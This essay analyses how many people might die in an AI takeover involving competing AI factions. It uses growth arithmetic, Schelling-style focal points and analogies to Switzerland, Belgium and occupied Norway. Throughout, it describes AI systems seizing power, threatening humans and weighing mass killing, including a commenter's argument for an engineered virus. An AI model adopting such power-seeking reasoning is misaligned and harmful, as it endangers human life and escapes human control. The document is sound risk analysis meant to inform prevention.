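Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Weak AI systems might kill many people to seize power, or carry out threats they had made to get humans to back down. An AI might also want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre. But he considered conflict between powerful AI systems "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover". A civilisation as a whole gains almost nothing by growing a few days sooner, but one side in a war might end up with a much larger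 share of everything by doing so.

Soares answered that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage and end any conflict quickly. He also stressed that his essay covers only an AI that does not care about humans at all. He thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

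If Soares is right about the decisive advantage, humans would not be between two factions for long. Their position would be closer to Switzerland's if Germany had won. Christiano's worry applies if several AI systems stay roughly equal in power for a while.

Another participant in the same discussion thought there was at most an 80% chance of several competing AI groups. He expected such groups to cooperate against humans anyway, as colonial powers often did while fighting one another. This precedent is less comforting than Switzerland, since rivalry among the European empires did not keep most of Africa independent.

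### What a month's delay would cost

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what keeping humans alive would require of AI systems that had seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He expects such systems to build factories and power plants so fast that the Earth would become uninhabitable unless they took care to prevent it. Taking that care would probably delay them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

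Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that are in a massive industrial race and cannot coordinate. If any one of them had to give up a substantial share of total resources to keep humans alive, even an AI that cared slightly about humans might let them die.

An example with invented numbers shows how a month could cost that much. Two AI factions start with equal capacity, meaning factories, power and computing, and both grow exponentially. One loses 30 days because it protects humans while it builds, and the other does not. If capacity doubles every *T* days, the faction that waited ends up with this share of the total:

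1 / (1 + 2^(30/*T*))

If capacity doubles every 60 days, the rival becomes about 1.41 times as large in 30 days, and the faction that waited holds 1/2.41, or 41%, of their combined capacity. If capacity doubles every 10 days, the rival becomes eight times as large, and the faction that waited holds 1/9, or 11%.

| Capacity doubles every | Share of the faction that lost 30 days | Part of its original half that it gave up |
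|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 49% | 3% |
| 60 days | 41% | 17% |
| 10 days | 11% | 78% |

Only the yearly row is based on an estimate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. With 2017 production methods, that economy could double its output about once a year. Binder thinks the true rate would be higher, because those methods were designed around human workers and the AI systems would invent better ones. Doubling every 60 days, let alone every 10, would require much better technology than today's.

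The delay might also be shorter than a month. A faction that lost only two days would keep 46.5% of the total even if capacity doubled every 10 days.

Yet even in the yearly row, war greatly increases what an AI must give up to protect humans. In peacetime, an AI would keep humans alive if it were willing to give up a billionth of its resources. In the yearly case, it would have to give up 3% of its capacity relative to its rival. In the 60-day case, it would have to give up 17%, more than a hundred million times the peacetime share. Greenblatt estimates perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would give up more than a thousandth for humans. Most AIs that would keep humans alive in peacetime might therefore not do so during a close race.

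A faction's share of capacity may not match what it ends up with. A faction with 41% might lose the war and get nothing, or hold out comfortably because defending is easier than attacking. If defence is much easier, a month's delay would matter less and the factions could protect humans without giving up much.

If both factions accept the delay, each still gets half of the total, a month later, and what it gives up to protect humans falls back to the tiny peacetime figure. The assumption that protecting humans does not slow the war effort is therefore false for a faction acting alone, but harmless if its rival slows down equally.

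### Could the factions agree to hold back?

To see whether such an agreement would last, suppose each faction values human survival as much as one percentage point of total capacity, and capacity doubles every 60 days. Humans survive only if both factions hold back, because either could ruin the climate on its own. If both hold back, each gets 50 points of capacity plus 1 for human survival, or 51. If one breaks the agreement while the other waits the full 30 days, it gets 59. Each would therefore gain by cheating even if it were sure the other would not.

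The result changes if the factions watch each other closely. Suppose the rival notices the cheating after one day and immediately abandons its own restraint. The cheater then has only a one-day lead, which gives it 50.3 points, and humans die. It would have done better to keep the agreement. But if capacity doubles every 10 days, a one-day lead gives the cheater 51.7 points, and cheating is again the better choice. Factions that grow faster therefore need to detect violations faster.

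With quick detection, each side should hold back if it expects the other to, and otherwise should not. The philosopher Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war this way in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side limits its war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

Both sides then need to know where the limit lies. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who called obvious points of agreement focal points. For example, people who have to name the same positive number without talking to each other tend to choose 1. In war, a focal point might be a coastline, a river or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling noted that an island makes a good stopping place because once one side has crossed the water, any further advance is only a matter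 of degree.

A ban on invading human territory could work like a coastline, since each faction could see when the other had crossed the border. But harm from industry is mostly a matter of degree. Waste heat, pollution and the use of farmland could all rise gradually, and the factions might disagree about when one of them had gone too far.

Goldstein thought the two sides in a war between AIs and humans would have few focal points in common. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare or threaten in return. Two AI factions would have more in common, since both would have data centres and power plants. They could agree not to attack these because each would suffer if the other broke the agreement.

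Humans would not get the same protection, because they would not belong to either side. Schelling thought that a limit holds better if the other side can answer a violation in kind. If one faction killed the people living near its rival's factories, the rival could retaliate against other humans, but this would deter the first faction only if it cared about those humans. Neutral states had the same problem in 1914 and 1940. Belgium's border was a very clear limit, but Germany crossed it because it did not fear any punishment that it could avoid by staying out.

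Goldstein suggests creating focal points in advance. Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that any fighting might stay at its borders. They could also use the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that each side publish a "price list" of what it would destroy in return for each attack. For example, the list might match each human city to a cluster of computers. In a war between two AI factions, a price list would protect cities only if one of them were willing to enforce it.

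Automatic retaliation could also start the fighting it was meant to prevent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which human states program their drone fleets to strike back whenever an enemy crosses a set line. Each response is too strong and crosses another line, until a world war kills almost everyone. AI factions that reacted within minutes could face the same danger. A faction that expected its rival to break an agreement might also move first, as each side had reason to do in Norway in March 1940.

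Fast growth in AI capabilities also makes promises less reliable. Goldstein points out that AI systems can improve suddenly, and that a side which expects to fall behind has a reason to attack while it can still win. That incentive would threaten any agreement between the factions, including one that protected humans.

### What humans could threaten

The armies of neutral states made invasion harder without threatening to attack the belligerents. Germany could leave Switzerland alone because the Swiss were not going to invade Germany. Humans would probably find it harder to threaten only an invader. They could sabotage data centres, launch missiles or build a competing AI, so a faction would have reason to fear humans even if it left them alone. Soares raises this concern in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he asks why one would leave "clever antagonists" at one's rear.

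One reader answered that AI systems could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using a tiny fraction of their resources. That seems plausible for an AI that already controls everything, but a faction at war might prefer to use the same computers against its rival.

Greenblatt thinks mass killing is more likely if the AIs are less powerful, because they would have a harder time securing a takeover without it. Humans may therefore be in the most danger when they are strong enough to threaten an AI faction but not to defeat it. The Dutch army of 1914 was in a better position because it was strong enough to delay the Germans but too weak to make them fear an attack.

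In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt and several readers disagreed about how useful killing people would be to an AI. One reader argued that almost any AI that still had to worry about humans would benefit from releasing an engineered virus once it had enough robots. Human coup leaders spare most of the population because they want people to rule over, but an AI would not need subjects. Greenblatt replied that killing people early would provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could gradually build up power. He also doubted that killing 90% of people would help an AI much more than killing 30%. But he accepted that mass killing becomes more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, since it might help at least one of them.

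A virus would also make it much easier for a faction to take human territory. If it killed the population, it would need no garrison, and the killing might divert few of its machines from the war.

### What humans could sell

Early in a war, the factions might still depend on human workers to run mines, power plants and chip factories. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that an AI takes a risk if it kills all humans before it can run its own supply chain. Humans would then have something in common with the Swedish miners and railway workers who supplied Germany, since attacking them would disrupt production the attacker needed.

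This protection would probably last some years. Binder estimates that if AI could do all human work today, electricity generation would take about four years to double, because it needs so much equipment. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. During the boom, factories might employ more people than before, since investors would compete for every available worker. Afterwards the robots would be far cheaper. A $30,000 machine that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock.

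Swedish mines and miners remained Germany's cheapest source of the ore they produced, so Germany kept buying it until Sweden stopped the trade in late 1944. An AI faction, by contrast, would be continually building a replacement for human labour. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. He also argues that a sufficiently capable AI would rather use the material in a person to build a better trading partner than keep trading with that person.

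In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, two AI systems announce that they are the new government, and a minority of humans sides with them. The AIs win a world war with these humans' help, then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained. Once the economy no longer needs people, the AIs use all living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, so it is not evidence that this would happen. But it shows why an alliance with a faction might protect humans only until the faction no longer needed them.

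Switzerland was also useful in ways that depended on its independence, such as issuing a currency that sellers across Europe trusted. Humans might try to be useful in a similar way by carrying messages between AI factions or checking that both sides kept an agreement. But the factions would have to trust human inspectors more than their own instruments, and they have no obvious reason to.

### Living on the battlefield

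In 1914 Switzerland lay beside the main German route into France, so both armies could fight without crossing it. Humans as a whole have no such separation from the places that AI factions would fight over. Goldstein observes that data centres may be inside human cities, so an attack on them could kill many people even if the attacker had no quarrel with humans. The factions would also want the land, electricity and water that people use.

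Some people would be further from the fighting than others. Armies would have little reason to land on an island with no data centres, useful minerals or value as a route. But it would share an atmosphere with everyone else, and the factions could make the island uninhabitable from a distance.

Probably the most important difference from the neutral states is that humans could die without being invaded. Belgium lost its independence because Germany invaded, so a stronger army or a better location might have saved it. Humans could die because factories heated the planet, or because machines needed the fields for something else. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, solar panels for machines earn more than crops and cover more and more farmland. Food supplies shrink, and pollution rises in some regions because it does not hurt the machines. Most people starve, although nobody intended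 to kill them, and an army at the border would make no difference.

An AI faction could also occupy human territory without killing the people who lived there. Germany conquered Norway in 1940, but more than 99% of Norwegian civilians survived the war. The record of the occupied states is therefore more relevant than that of the neutrals to whether humans would survive losing control.

But most Norwegians survived because of conditions that might not hold for humans under AI rule. The Germans needed the same air and food as the Norwegians, and benefited when most people stayed at work. Neither condition stopped the Nazis from killing people they wanted dead, such as the Jews. Needing few resources to stay alive does not protect people from an occupier that wants to kill them. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are unlikely to want this, and puts the chance that such a wish would cause many deaths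 at about 8%.

### How many people might die

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill around half of the people alive at the time, on average, and that the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%. He also counts people as dead if they are changed against their will so thoroughly that they effectively become someone else.

The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. They might care a little about humans, or expect a reward from others who do, possibly including aliens they meet later. He also sees about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough to keep humans alive. After some adjustments, this gives about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.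 He then adds deaths from the struggle for power and from AIs that want to kill humans.

These figures average over many possible takeovers, and a race between AIs that cannot coordinate is one of several ways he thinks a slight motive could fail. The risk from industrial expansion would be higher than his 25% in a war between evenly matched factions that had failed to agree, but he does not give a separate estimate for that case.

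A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans might still use none of its resources to help them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Similarly, if preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, an AI might prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he means an AI willing to give up a small fraction of its resources, however rich it is. He pointed out that people have motives like this, since few would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He and his critics mainly disagree about whether AI systems would have such motives too, and nobody has good evidence about it yet.

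Levin, another writer on AI risk, disagrees with Greenblatt about intermediate death tolls. He expects either few deaths or the deaths of nearly everyone. He argues that if the oceans began to heat up, humans would fight back desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that societies protect people well until their defences collapse, and that deaths then rise very quickly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He adds that AI systems may behave irrationally, so they might not carefully calculate how few resources it would take to keep humans alive.

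Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions, at 29%. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

Levin compares this to airliner crashes. Among crashes with at least one death, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half. The German occupations suggest that partial outcomes are more common than the comparison implies. Germany set out to murder every Jew within its reach, yet more than half of those in Belgium survived. But many survivors lived because they could hide among other people, escape to a neutral country or wait for the Allied armies. Humans might have none of these options after an AI takeover,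 and that makes Levin's view more plausible than the airliner comparison does. In a war between factions, one of them might rescue the surviving humans, as the Allies did, if it had any use for them.

### What favours humans

Keeping humans alive would set a faction back most during the war and hardly at all afterwards. A faction that had won, or had made a lasting peace, could slow down for a month without losing anything to a rival. Keeping humans alive would then take less than a billionth of its resources, which is Greenblatt's peacetime figure. To show how little this is, Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's own resources comes to about $100 a year, and that people would spend more than that on many causes they barely care about.

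This is the reverse of the neutral states' position. Switzerland and Sweden were safer while Germany was fighting than they would have been after a German victory. Humans would be in more danger while the factions fought, but a victorious faction would have less reason to let them die, provided it cared about them at least slightly. If it did not care at all, Soares's argument would apply again.

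A faction might also protect humans during the war without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive in shelters would set a faction back less than preserving the planet. A faction that cared slightly about humans might therefore shelter some of them instead of accepting a month's delay. In the 10-day example, cutting the delay from 30 days to one would raise the faction's share from 11% to 48%. The people in shelters would survive the war, but in much worse conditions than people had in occupied Norway.

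The factions might also need human allies during the fighting, and Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people could help an AI keep them. Humans would then have some influence while the factions are evenly matched and robots are still scarce. They could use it to demand protected areas or shelters while the factions still need their help, just as middle powers have more leverage before one country pulls far ahead.

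Finally, AI systems might be better than human governments at making agreements and checking that others keep them. They could then avoid the war, or at least agree on a common delay. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* warned that several AIs could just as easily divide everything among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiations. An agreement would remove the pressure of the race, but humans would still need at least one faction to bring up human survival.
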